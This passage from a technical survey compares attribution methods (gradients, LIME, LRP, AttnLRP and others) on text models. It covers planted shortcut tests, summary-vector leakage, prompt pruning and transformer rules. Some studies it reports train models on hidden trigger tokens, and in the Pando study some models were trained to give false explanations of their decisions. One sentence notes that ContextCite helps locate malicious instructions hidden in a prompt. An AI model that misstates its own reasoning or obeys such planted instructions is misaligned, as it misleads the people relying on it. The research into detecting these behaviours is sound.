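| Data and shortcut | BERT: gradient length | BERT: gradient × input | BERT: LIME | LSTM: gradient length | LSTM: gradient × input | LSTM: LIME |
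|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
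| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

On BERT, the gradient length reaches a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings, while gradient × input never gets above 0.59. On the LSTM, gradient × input finds every single token, while the gradient length scores about 0.5 for all the two-token rules. A precision of 0.5 would result from finding one token and missing the other each time, and the mean ranks for toxicity fit this. Finding both tokens there means going down the ranking 13 words on average for an ordered pair and 26 for a token in context.

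The gradient length does worst on single tokens in toxic comments, where its precision is only 0.37. Its mean rank there is 2, however, so the planted token is usually near the top. Someone who looked at the three or four strongest words in the heat map would often see it.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient length works better on BERT because the model's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, may make the gradients less noisy. They did not check this explanation. The test also suits unsigned methods such as SA and the gradient length, because it depends only on which tokens matter, not on which label they support.

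A signed method can get a lower score for reasonable attributions. Suppose a model learns the ordered-pair rule by treating "#0" as evidence for label 0 and "#1" as evidence for label 1, with extra weight for whichever comes first. When "#0" comes first, "#1" counts against the predicted label, so a signed method that correctly reflects this will rank "#1" near the bottom and score 0.5. But this can't explain gradient × input's poor results for single tokens on BERT, since the single token is the only evidence for the label.

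In another version of the test set, the planted rule always contradicted the text's original label. Ordinary sentiment words were then evidence against the predicted label, so giving them a high positive score for that label would be wrong. The results were very similar.

### Small choices in the set-up

The gradient length and the mean of the gradient both reduce a word's list of derivatives to one number, but they give very different results. On BERT, the mean had a precision of 0.34 to 0.46. Positive and negative derivatives cancel when averaged, much as they do in Hao's counting network. Bastings and colleagues say this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used means, found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

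Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. On BERT with a baseline of zeros, its precision matched that of gradient × input to two decimal places in all nine settings. A likely reason is that BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before using them. If so, multiplying all the embeddings by $\alpha$ leaves the class score unchanged and only divides the gradient by $\alpha$:

$$s(\alpha X) = s(X) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla s(\alpha X) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla s(X)$$

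Every step between the baseline and the text then gives the same word ranking, so averaging over 100 or 1,000 steps is no better than using one. With mask symbols as the baseline, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 for single tokens in IMDB reviews but stayed at 0.47 for ordered pairs in toxic comments. Using the probability instead of the class score made little difference to the other gradient-based methods. With the mask baseline, however, it lowered the precision of integrated gradients from 0.69 to about 0.28 for single tokens in toxic comments.

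On the same task, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of each text to 0.98 with 1,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word symbol mostly worked better than replacing them with the mask symbol or deleting them. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the fine-tuning data contained unknown words but no mask symbols.

All these figures come from one trained model per setting, so small differences may not be repeatable. Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, and the results for gradient × input don't show how it would perform, because the two methods give the same scores only on ReLU networks.

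### Shortcuts that the model only partly relies on

The planted tokens are symbols that no reviewer would write, and they fully determine the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticised such extreme shortcuts and used actors' names instead. They replaced names in IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews.

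The model learned the shortcut even when very few training reviews contained the names. With shortcuts in 0.3% of the training set, it classified 84.1% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54.3% after the "bad" actor's name was inserted. With shortcuts in 1% of the training set, it misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even when only 80% of the reviews with a given name had the matching label, inserting the name in the wrong kind of review lowered accuracy by 4 points.

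At the 0.3% level, the model uses the name along with the rest of the review, so the name is not necessarily the most important word. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore test only whether a method gives the bad actor's name a higher score than a random name when each is inserted in a separate copy of a positive review. LIME and a new method called Head-based Token Attribution separated the two kinds of names better than integrated gradients did.

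Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The new method finds the heads whose output pushes strongly towards one label, then traces that output back to the words. Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after examining how GPT-2 processes the planted names, so a good result on names was likely. They acknowledge that it may work less well for other shortcuts. It needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needed 3,000.

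Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use ordinary words instead of artificial tokens in *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A BERT model has to identify the version. Only the changed words carry information about the label, so the test measures how much of the total relevance falls on them.

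Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, but no method matched a baseline that uses the covariance between words and labels in the data. That baseline doesn't use the model at all, so its higher score shows that the answer key describes the dataset. If BERT has learned from other texts to associate "kitchen" with "she", a faithful method should mark "kitchen" and will score lower for it. Wilming and colleagues accept that the test is about the data and use it partly to detect such biases. But a low score alone doesn't show whether the model or the attribution method caused it. The protocol with "#0" and "#1" has less of this problem, because its checks confirm what the model relies on.

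### Planted rules in larger models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted more complicated rules in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each input describes a case with ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the model answers yes or no. A randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models this way and kept only those that were right more than 95% of the time on new cases.

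Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest didn't learn to give an explanation. This matters because a test of relevance scores proves little if the user could have asked the model for its rule.

To evaluate a method, Zhong and colleagues gave another language model ten cases with their answers and the method's scores. That model had to work out the rule, which a further model then applied to new cases. When the trained models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as using any tool to examine their internals. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based scores raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The largest gains came from relevance patching (RelP), which replaces ordinary gradients with propagation rules from LRP. Several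 popular tools for interpreting a model's internal representations gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients helped because they track which fields affect the decision, while most other tools mainly reflect which field a word belongs to and what value it has. The result supports LRP's rules, though the gains are modest. It also depends on how well the second model uses the scores, so it measures faithfulness less directly than checking which fields rank highest.

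They give up some realism for control, and argue that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to cope with real models. That is reasonable for trained networks like theirs, but simple models are not always easier for attribution methods. Hao's bracket network is far simpler than any language model, yet gradients failed on it completely because of its unusual weights. Doing well in an artificial setting also does not guarantee doing well elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues claim only that their models behave almost as if they contained explicit decision trees.

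Planted rules can also test how methods handle words that act together. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, built 86 cases around hidden trigger words for decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models have 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In some cases either of two words triggers a decision, and in others both are necessary. When either word is enough, scores based on removing one word at a time miss both, just as occlusion missed the a's in "aacb".

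Delaunay therefore also scored pairs of words with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from many altered copies of the text. When either word alone was enough, the pair scores revealed the rule in 57.1 to 82.1% of cases if KernelSHAP used probabilities, and in 89.3 to 100% if it used log-odds, which don't level off as the probability approaches 1. Delaunay did not test LRP.

In a planted-shortcut test, the tester knows which word to look for, but a person debugging a real model does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines that harder situation and, as its title indicates, suggests that explanations may not help much. The planted examples suggest why, since anyone would be suspicious of a highlighted "#0" in a film review, but a highlighted actor's name looks like an ordinary part of the review. To recognise the name as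 a shortcut, a user would have to notice it in many heat maps, and the planted names appeared in only about three in a thousand reviews in Eshuijs and colleagues' training data.

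## Putting relevance scores to work in a second task

Another program can use relevance scores to represent a document, pick out its key sentences or shorten a prompt. If the program does better with one method's scores than with another's, that counts in favour of the first method. But scores can be useful without describing the model correctly, and Arras and colleagues' newsgroup study illustrates how this can happen.

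### Document summary vectors

Arras and colleagues used relevance scores to turn each newsgroup post into a single vector. They multiplied each word's embedding by the word's relevance and added up the results:

$$d_i = \sum_t R_t\, e_{t,i}$$

A finer version works dimension by dimension. It uses the relevance $R_{t,i}$ of each number in the embedding, before LRP or SA adds these up to score the word:

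$$d_i = \sum_t R_{t,i}\, e_{t,i}$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "orbit" had the embedding (2, 1) with relevances of 3 and −1. Its word score is the sum of those relevances, 2. Multiplying the whole embedding by that score gives (4, 2), which "orbit" adds to the first kind of vector. Multiplying each number by its own relevance gives (6, −1), which it adds to the second. Arras and colleagues expected the second kind to help with words that have several meanings, because it can keep only the part of the embedding that matters for the topic.

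The linear support vector machine (SVM) has no embeddings. Its vectors have one entry for each of the 70,631 words in the vocabulary. Each entry is the word's relevance if the post contains the word and zero otherwise.

The second task was meant to compare models, which deletion curves can't do because removing a word from the SVM's word counts is a different operation from zeroing an embedding in a convolutional network. Arras and colleagues called one model more explainable than another if its relevance scores were more helpful for a related task, in this case sorting the summary vectors by topic.

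They measured this with an explanatory power index. They computed the relevance scores for the predicted class, scaled every vector to length 1 and split the test posts randomly in half. Each post in one half then got the most common true topic among its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other half. They repeated this for ten random splits and reported the average accuracy for the best $K$:

$$\text{index} = \max_K \frac{1}{10} \sum_{s=1}^{10} \text{accuracy}(K, s)$$

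The table gives the results for the network with two-word filters and for the SVM. TFIDF weights words by how rare they are across posts and uses no classifier.

| Weighting | Network (embeddings) | SVM (word list) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP by dimension | 0.8076 | not applicable |
| SA by dimension | 0.7993 | not applicable |
| LRP by word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| SA by word | 0.7767 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
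| None (all words equal) | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

Arras and colleagues found that LRP's lead over TFIDF was significant at the 0.05 level, both on the SVM and, by dimension, on all three networks. The network's lead over the SVM was significant only at the 0.10 level. They reported no test of LRP against SA. The gap between those two methods is 0.0083 by dimension, or about 31 of the roughly 3,750 posts in each half. LRP beat SA in all seven comparisons across the three networks and the SVM, so its lead may well be real, but the comparisons all use the same posts.

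The comparison between models is also uneven because the word-list vectors already do much better than the embeddings with TFIDF weights, which involve neither model. LRP adds 0.126 to the network's TFIDF baseline but only 0.039 to the SVM's, so the gap between the models appears to depend heavily on whether they are compared by final score or by gain.

### The prediction inside the vector

Arras and colleagues call the vectors unsupervised because making them doesn't require the true topics of the test posts. But the network learned from labelled posts, and its predictions are right about 80% of the time. A vector that contained only the predicted topic would therefore get an index of about 0.80.

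| Model | Own accuracy (%) | Index with LRP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one-word filters | 79.79 | 80.45 |
| Network, two-word filters | 80.19 | 80.76 |
| Network, three-word filters | 79.75 | 80.34 |
| SVM | 80.10 | 79.78 |

Every index is within 0.7 points of the model's accuracy. An index can be slightly higher than the accuracy because the neighbours' true topics add information, and because Arras and colleagues left out 25 posts with at most one word.

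A deliberately useless method could do about as well. Choose a fixed vector $v^{(k)}$ for each topic $k$. In every post that the network assigns to topic $k$, give the first word the relevances

$$R_{1,i} = \frac{v^{(k)}_i}{e_{1,i}}$$

and give all other words zero. (This works if the first word's embedding contains no zeros.) The summary vector is then exactly $v^{(k)}$, so the neighbours reveal the predicted topic and the index is about 0.80. The heat map would highlight the first word of every post.

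LRP and SA don't do this on purpose, but their formulas also let the prediction through. On these networks LRP is close to gradient × input, so its vector is roughly

$$d_i \approx \sum_t \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{t,i}}\, e_{t,i}^2$$

With LRP, the embedding values are squared, so the signs in the vector come from the gradient, which depends on the predicted topic's weights. With SA, the gradient is squared instead, and the signs come from the embeddings. LRP's vectors may therefore contain more information about the predicted topic, which could explain LRP's small lead even if its scores were no more accurate. SA's vectors also reveal the prediction through common words. In the SVM, SA gives "the" the same relevance in every post assigned to sci.med, and generally a different relevance in posts assigned to another topic.

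*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution method can leak the predicted class in this way and make the class seem more likely than it is. Programs that select inputs can do the same. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a selector for digit images that learned to encode its prediction in which pixels it kept, regardless of which pixels mattered.

The newsgroup study does not include a control that adds the predicted topic to the TFIDF vectors. If adding it raised their index to about 0.80, LRP's advantage over TFIDF would be little evidence that its word scores are better.

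A near-tie on the index is also poor evidence that two methods are equally faithful. SA comes within 0.01 of LRP here, although it clearly lost to LRP in the deletion tests on the same networks. One likely reason is that the two methods usually agree on a post's top word, and the words with the highest relevance dominate the sum. They agree on the top word in 81.9% of posts for the network with two-word filters but only 50.9% for the SVM, where LRP's lead by word is larger (0.014 against 0.008). Whether the top words or the leaked prediction matter more, the index is not very sensitive to the lower ranks and the signs, where LRP and SA differ most.

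### Judging the vectors by eye

Arras and colleagues also plotted the vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects them onto the directions in which they vary most. They coloured the newsgroup posts by six broad categories. LRP by dimension gave clear clusters, SA gave looser ones, and TFIDF and plain averages gave none. Leakage could also produce this pattern, since posts with the same predicted topic usually have the same true topic.

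The problem is worse in the 2019 study of LSTMs, in which Arras and colleagues built vectors for film-review sentences. They judged the LRP plot the most structured, with neutral sentences between positive and negative ones. But they had computed relevance for each sentence's true class, because the network was wrong more often than right, so the true labels helped shape the plot.

One of their variants shows this especially clearly. It multiplies each number $h_i$ in the network's final state by its LRP relevance. With a linear output layer, and ignoring the stabiliser, that relevance is $w_{c,i} h_i$, where $w_{c,i}$ is the weight for the true class $c$. The new vector is

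$$R_i h_i = w_{c,i}\, h_i^2$$

Every nonzero entry has the same sign as the true class's weight, so the signs can reveal the true class. When Arras and colleagues plotted the final state without this step, the result looked much like a plain average of the word embeddings. They note that a practical application would use the predicted class, so the vectors would contain information about the prediction instead of the true label.

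### Extracting sentences

An earlier test used text instead of vectors. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) trained a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews and scored each sentence by the size of its gradient × input. They then gave only the top sentences to a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-frequency model they had trained on full reviews. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent.

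| Sentences kept | Chosen by the network's scores | Chosen by a shallower baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.12 | 82.26 | 80.02 |
| 3 | 82.59 | 81.48 | 77.15 |
| 2 | 81.71 | 80.39 | 74.48 |

The classifier scored 83.04% on full reviews, so three well-chosen sentences were almost as good as the whole text. But reviewers tend to repeat their opinion, and the classifier scored 80.02% even on five random sentences. The test separates methods better when it keeps fewer sentences.

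Denil and colleagues wanted to know whether the extracts preserved information about the label. The test measures that, but not whether the network relied on the extracted sentences. A program that chose sentences using the Naive Bayes classifier's own word weights might do even better without using the network at all.

### Rules built from phrases

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used relevance scores to replace an LSTM with a list of phrases. They introduced cell decomposition for this purpose, which writes the exponential of a class score as a product of one factor per word. To score a phrase, they multiplied its words' factors for each of the two classes, averaged over all the places where the phrase occurs, and took the ratio:

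$$S_1 = \frac{\text{average of } \prod_l \beta_{1,l}}{\text{average of } \prod_l \beta_{2,l}}$$

Here $\beta_{1,l}$ is the factor of the phrase's $l$-th word for class 1. If a phrase's factors multiply to 3 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", its score for "positive" is 6. The new classifier goes down the ranked list until it finds a phrase that occurs in the text, then returns that phrase's class.

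The tests used Yelp reviews, SST sentences and WikiMovies, a task that involves using Wikipedia articles to answer questions about films. "Cell difference" is a simpler score that doesn't account for how much of a word's contribution the network later forgets. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
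| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradient length | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

This design avoids the leak in the summary vectors. The rules are fixed before the test, so the LSTM's prediction for a test document can't influence them. The gradient length is at a disadvantage, though, because it has no sign.

The gaps between the three sets of rules also depend on the question. The rules scored 86, 85 and 45% for finding a film's director, but 78, 77 and 78% for finding a film from an actor's name. Some questions are evidently easy enough that even crude scores lead to the right phrases.

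The table reports accuracy against the correct answers, not agreement with the LSTM. A rule can also fail because the phrase list is too simple, even if the relevance scores are right. For example, "gets the job done" usually signals approval, but SST labels the sentence "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental" as negative.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) judges an explanation by how much it helps a student model learn to imitate a teacher model. The student receives explanations only during training, so they can't give away the teacher's answer at test time. Attention weights helped most, perhaps partly because a student with its own attention weights can copy the teacher's directly.

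Results from this design can differ from those of tests that show the explanation at prediction time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared the two kinds of test on language models that answer questions. When a fixed template turned relevance scores into sentences, gains in one test correlated weakly or negatively with gains in the other. Scores can help a reader guess one answer without helping a student learn how the model generally behaves.

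### Choosing what to keep in a prompt

More recent work uses relevance scores to shorten the text that a language model reads. In *ContextCite* (2024), the model answers a question from a long text, and the method removes random sets of sentences to estimate which ones influenced the answer. The model then answers again from the top-scored sentences alone. Llama-3-8B gave better answers this way on two datasets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The scores also helped find malicious instructions hidden in the text. When an attack had succeeded, these instructions ranked first more than 95% of the time.

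Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced the computation needed for such pruning with a method called AT2. It learns how much weight to give each of a model's attention heads by predicting the effects of removing text. They tested it on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs information from two passages mixed with irrelevant ones. Giving the model just those two passages worked better than giving it the full text. Keeping the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved answers more than keeping those ranked highest by ContextCite's method with 32 removals or by a plain average of the attention weights.

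A method therefore does well at pruning if it finds the passages that contain the answer. The model often used those passages, but a search engine could also find them by comparing passages with the question, without examining the model. If the model's first answer came from a misleading passage, a faithful method would keep that passage and might preserve the error.

The link to faithfulness is weaker still when scores from one model are used to shorten another model's prompt. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) scored tokens on a small BERT model with two attribution methods, GlobEnc and DecompX, then gave the highest-scored tokens to larger language models. GlobEnc combines attention weights with the sizes of the vectors they act on. DecompX also covers the rest of the network and had scored higher for accuracy in earlier tests. The table shows the accuracy of o3-mini,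 a model from early 2025, in classifying the sentiment of texts cut to half their tokens. Its accuracy on the full texts was about 0.96.

| Half of the tokens kept | GlobEnc | DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored | 0.932 | 0.641 |
| Random | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Lowest-scored | 0.626 | 0.696 |

The tokens that DecompX ranked highest were less useful than random tokens, and less useful even than the ones it ranked lowest. On mathematical problems the order reversed, and o3-mini solved 53.3% with the half of the tokens that DecompX ranked highest, compared with 33.2% with GlobEnc's top half. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that DecompX's finer-grained scores help with reasoning but might overwhelm models on other tasks.

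They also found that o3-mini still classified 91.4% of texts correctly when given only the 80% of tokens that GlobEnc ranked lowest. They suspect that the models had seen the test data in training, but acknowledge that ordinary robustness to missing words could also explain the result. Either way, a high score after compression doesn't prove that the method kept the right tokens.

DecompX's poor result is not evidence that it describes BERT badly. Raiyan and colleagues did not check whether the tokens that matter to BERT also matter to the larger models, so a method could be perfectly faithful to BERT and still choose the wrong tokens for o3-mini.

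## Testing word relevance in models that generate text

A classifier produces one output for a whole text, but a summarization model produces a new output for each word it writes. Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, applied LRP to a summarization model. For each news article, they generated a heat map for each of the first 50 words of the summary, and the 50 maps were almost identical.

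In their model, one LSTM reads up to 400 words of the article and another writes the summary. An attention mechanism lets the second LSTM draw on different parts of the article at each step. The attention weights changed drastically from one summary word to the next, but LRP's maps hardly did. Cutting off the relevance that flows through the attention mechanism also made little difference to the maps. Tuckey and colleagues suspect that most information passes between the two LSTMs by another route. The maps also missed words that seemed important. For example, one summary was largely about a video of a plane crash, but its map did not highlight "video" in the article.

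To test the maps, they averaged the size of each article word's relevance over all 50, then deleted either the top 7% of words or the bottom 7%. The summary of the article about the crash kept repeating the symbol for unknown words when the top words were deleted, but still had readable sentences when the bottom words were. For another article, the two deletions damaged the summary about equally. Neither article's map looked better than the other's, so the difference showed only in the deletion test.

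Tuckey and colleagues give examples but no totals, so it is unclear how often the maps fail. They also averaged the maps before testing, so the result can't show whether any single map is accurate for its own summary word.

### Which decision to explain

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, so each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Any attribution method for classifiers can explain one of these scores. The tester has to choose which step to explain, and often an alternative token to compare with the one the model chose.

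The alternative matters because much of a token's score has nothing to do with the decision of interest. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for a trip plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without any commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. An explanation of the comma's score alone would include everything that makes punctuation likely at that point. Tan and colleagues instead explain the difference between the scores of the wrong token and a better one, in this case "and":

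$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token})$$

As with the two verb forms in the agreement test, anything that raises the scores of the comma and "and" equally cancels out. A word with positive relevance pushed the model towards the comma, and a word with negative relevance pushed it towards "and". Tuckey and colleagues did not try contrastive targets, which might also have made the 50 summary maps less alike if the maps were similar because the same article words raised the scores of many summary words at once.

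Tan and colleagues required that inserting the alternative token correct the model's failure, and such a token is often hard to find. On four benchmarks, only 17 to 41% of the failures passed their selection. On the instruction-following and agent benchmarks, about two-thirds of failures were excluded because no suitable alternative existed. The method therefore covers mistakes caused by a single token but not those that build up over many steps. The choice of alternative seems to matter less. For 12 failures, they tried three other alternatives each, and on average 7.5 of the ten most relevant tokens stayed the same.

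Another option is to explain the whole response at once. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the prompt token at position $t$ by comparing two probabilities of the response $r$:

$$R_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{P(r \mid \text{prompt with position } t \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator is the response's average probability when every token in the vocabulary is tried at that position, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it there. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.2 with the original word and 0.02 with the only plausible substitute, and the two words are equally likely in context. The average is 0.11, so the relevance is log(0.2/0.11), or about 0.6.

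This avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves, but it measures something different from deletion. If the context allows only one word at a position, the average equals the original probability and the word gets a relevance of zero, however much the model relies on it. The method also needs a lot of computation. Shilpika and colleagues compared it with five others, including gradient × input, LIME and occlusion, on six models. They report that it usually did better than the others or came close, but they used only seven prompts, which is too few for a reliable ranking.

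One of their examples does include a direct check. The prompt began with "Passage", and the second part of that word had negative relevance. Llama-3.2-1B preferred an ending that would suit "Sentence". Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" made the muddled response more coherent.

### LRP rules for transformers

In a transformer, each token has three vectors called a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies a token's query by the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The token receives the sum of those tokens' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Normalisation layers rescale each token's vector to a standard size. LRP needs rules for the multiplications, the softmax and the normalisation.

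Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that existing attribution methods can badly violate conservation in transformers. For example, suppose a normalisation layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. Gradient × input gives the two inputs relevances of 0.54 and −0.54 for that output. Conservation requires these to add up to 0.85, but they add up to zero because doubling both inputs would leave the output unchanged.

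Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the divisor as a constant. The first input then gets the full 0.85 and the second gets nothing. CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the values. The same rule gives the gates of an LSTM no relevance, and it has the same drawback here. In a question about when a space probe was launched, the word "when" might steer the model's attention towards a year. CP-LRP would credit the year but give "when" no credit for directing attention there.

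Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass relevance to the attention weights too. When two signals are multiplied, each gets half:

$$R_a = R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_j$$

The attention weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. If $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the resulting attention weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

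This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone. The relevance $R_i$ then passes to the query and the key, again in equal shares.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, inputs of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the rule assigns a relevance of 0.27 to the first input and 0 to the second. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 0.73 to a hidden bias, since a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

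A drawback of the formula is that the division of relevance between the two tokens depends on a constant that has no effect on the model's output. Adding 2 to both inputs leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances change from 0.27 and 0 to 0.81 and −0.54, which have the same sum.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that neither version needs special code for every layer. A tester can change a few operations so that they give the same outputs but different gradients, then run ordinary gradient × input. For AttnLRP, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

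Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5, and on image models. They report that it was much more faithful than the alternatives, and that averaging gradients, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do, did not fix the noisy gradients in large transformers. However, Tan and colleagues note that AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP in those tests was small. Much of its advantage over gradients may therefore come from what the two versions of LRP share, such as how they treat normalisation.

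New methods tend to score best on the tests in the papers that introduce them. This happened with AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through the attention layers. When researchers from AttnLRP's institute compared the three on verb agreement, the best-scoring method depended on the model family.

### Masking tokens until the mistake disappears

Tan and colleagues had chosen AttnLRP for their main analysis, but they had no attribution method of their own to promote. They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP and the plain gradient on 60 failures from tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

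| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures where the output changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The gradient baseline appears to be the gradient's length, which has no sign and so can't distinguish words that caused the mistake from words that opposed it. Gradient × input has signs and would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison also lacks a random ranking to show how easily masking any words changes the output. A changed output may still be wrong, although Tan and colleagues call it a fix.

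Tan and colleagues also cite the comma example as a sign that LRP is more faithful than the gradient. The gradient ranked "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while both versions of LRP gave more relevance to words such as "not allowed" and "commas". But the model had just broken the rule about commas, so the rule may have had little effect on its output. A map that highlights the rule is more plausible, but only the masking test gives evidence about whether it is more faithful.

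Speed matters with prompts this long. The agent tasks averaged 12,374 input tokens, so occlusion would need more than 12,000 runs of the model to explain a single output token, while LRP still needs only two passes. The results still need careful reading. The marker at the start of the input often receives very large relevance because transformers tend to direct spare attention to it, so Tan and colleagues left such markers out when scaling their heat maps.

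In most of the instruction-following, coding and agent failures, the two annotators judged that the heat map showed the cause. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 and chose the digit 0 instead of 1, an arithmetic slip that no word in the prompt accounts for. The judgments about the other failures are less certain than they seem. Before the annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on 47 to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of the coding cases.

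### Zeroing tokens in factual, reading and sentiment tasks

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, which introduces their method, LTP. LTP starts from the vector the model uses to score the correct next token and carries it backwards through the network to each input position. A token's relevance is the dot product of the resulting vector and the token's embedding.

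The test sets token embeddings to zero and tracks the probability of the correct next token. "Disruption" corresponds to comprehensiveness and "recovery" to sufficiency, but both measure the area under the curve of the remaining probability instead of the drop in probability. Low disruption and high recovery are therefore good, and the total is recovery minus disruption. The tasks were completing factual sentences (Known 1000), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb). The first three columns are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for the older Llama-2-7B.

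| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb | IMDb, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 | 26.32 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 | 31.85 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 | 1.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 | 15.89 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 | −18.54 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 | 8.74 |
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 | −1.18 |

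Jantsch and colleagues rank LTP first on all three tasks with Llama 3.1 and say that other models give the same order. But on Llama 2, averaged attention weights beat LTP on film reviews. Attention weights also came close to LTP on SQuAD with Llama 3.1, where they did slightly better on disruption alone (17.06 against 17.73). Attention may do well on SQuAD because the model can copy a short answer from the paragraph, which requires attending to the words it copies, whereas the opinion in a film review is spread over many words.

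LTP's closest relative is missing from the table. LTP borrows AttnLRP's softmax rule, and its default settings send half the relevance in an attention layer to the value and a quarter each to the query and the key. These are the proportions that AttnLRP's rules imply, apart from the share that the softmax absorbs. Without AttnLRP in the comparison, the results can't show whether LTP improves on it. (Huang and Chan's corrected soft deletion test on Llama and Mistral, which found only small differences between most methods, did not settle this either.)

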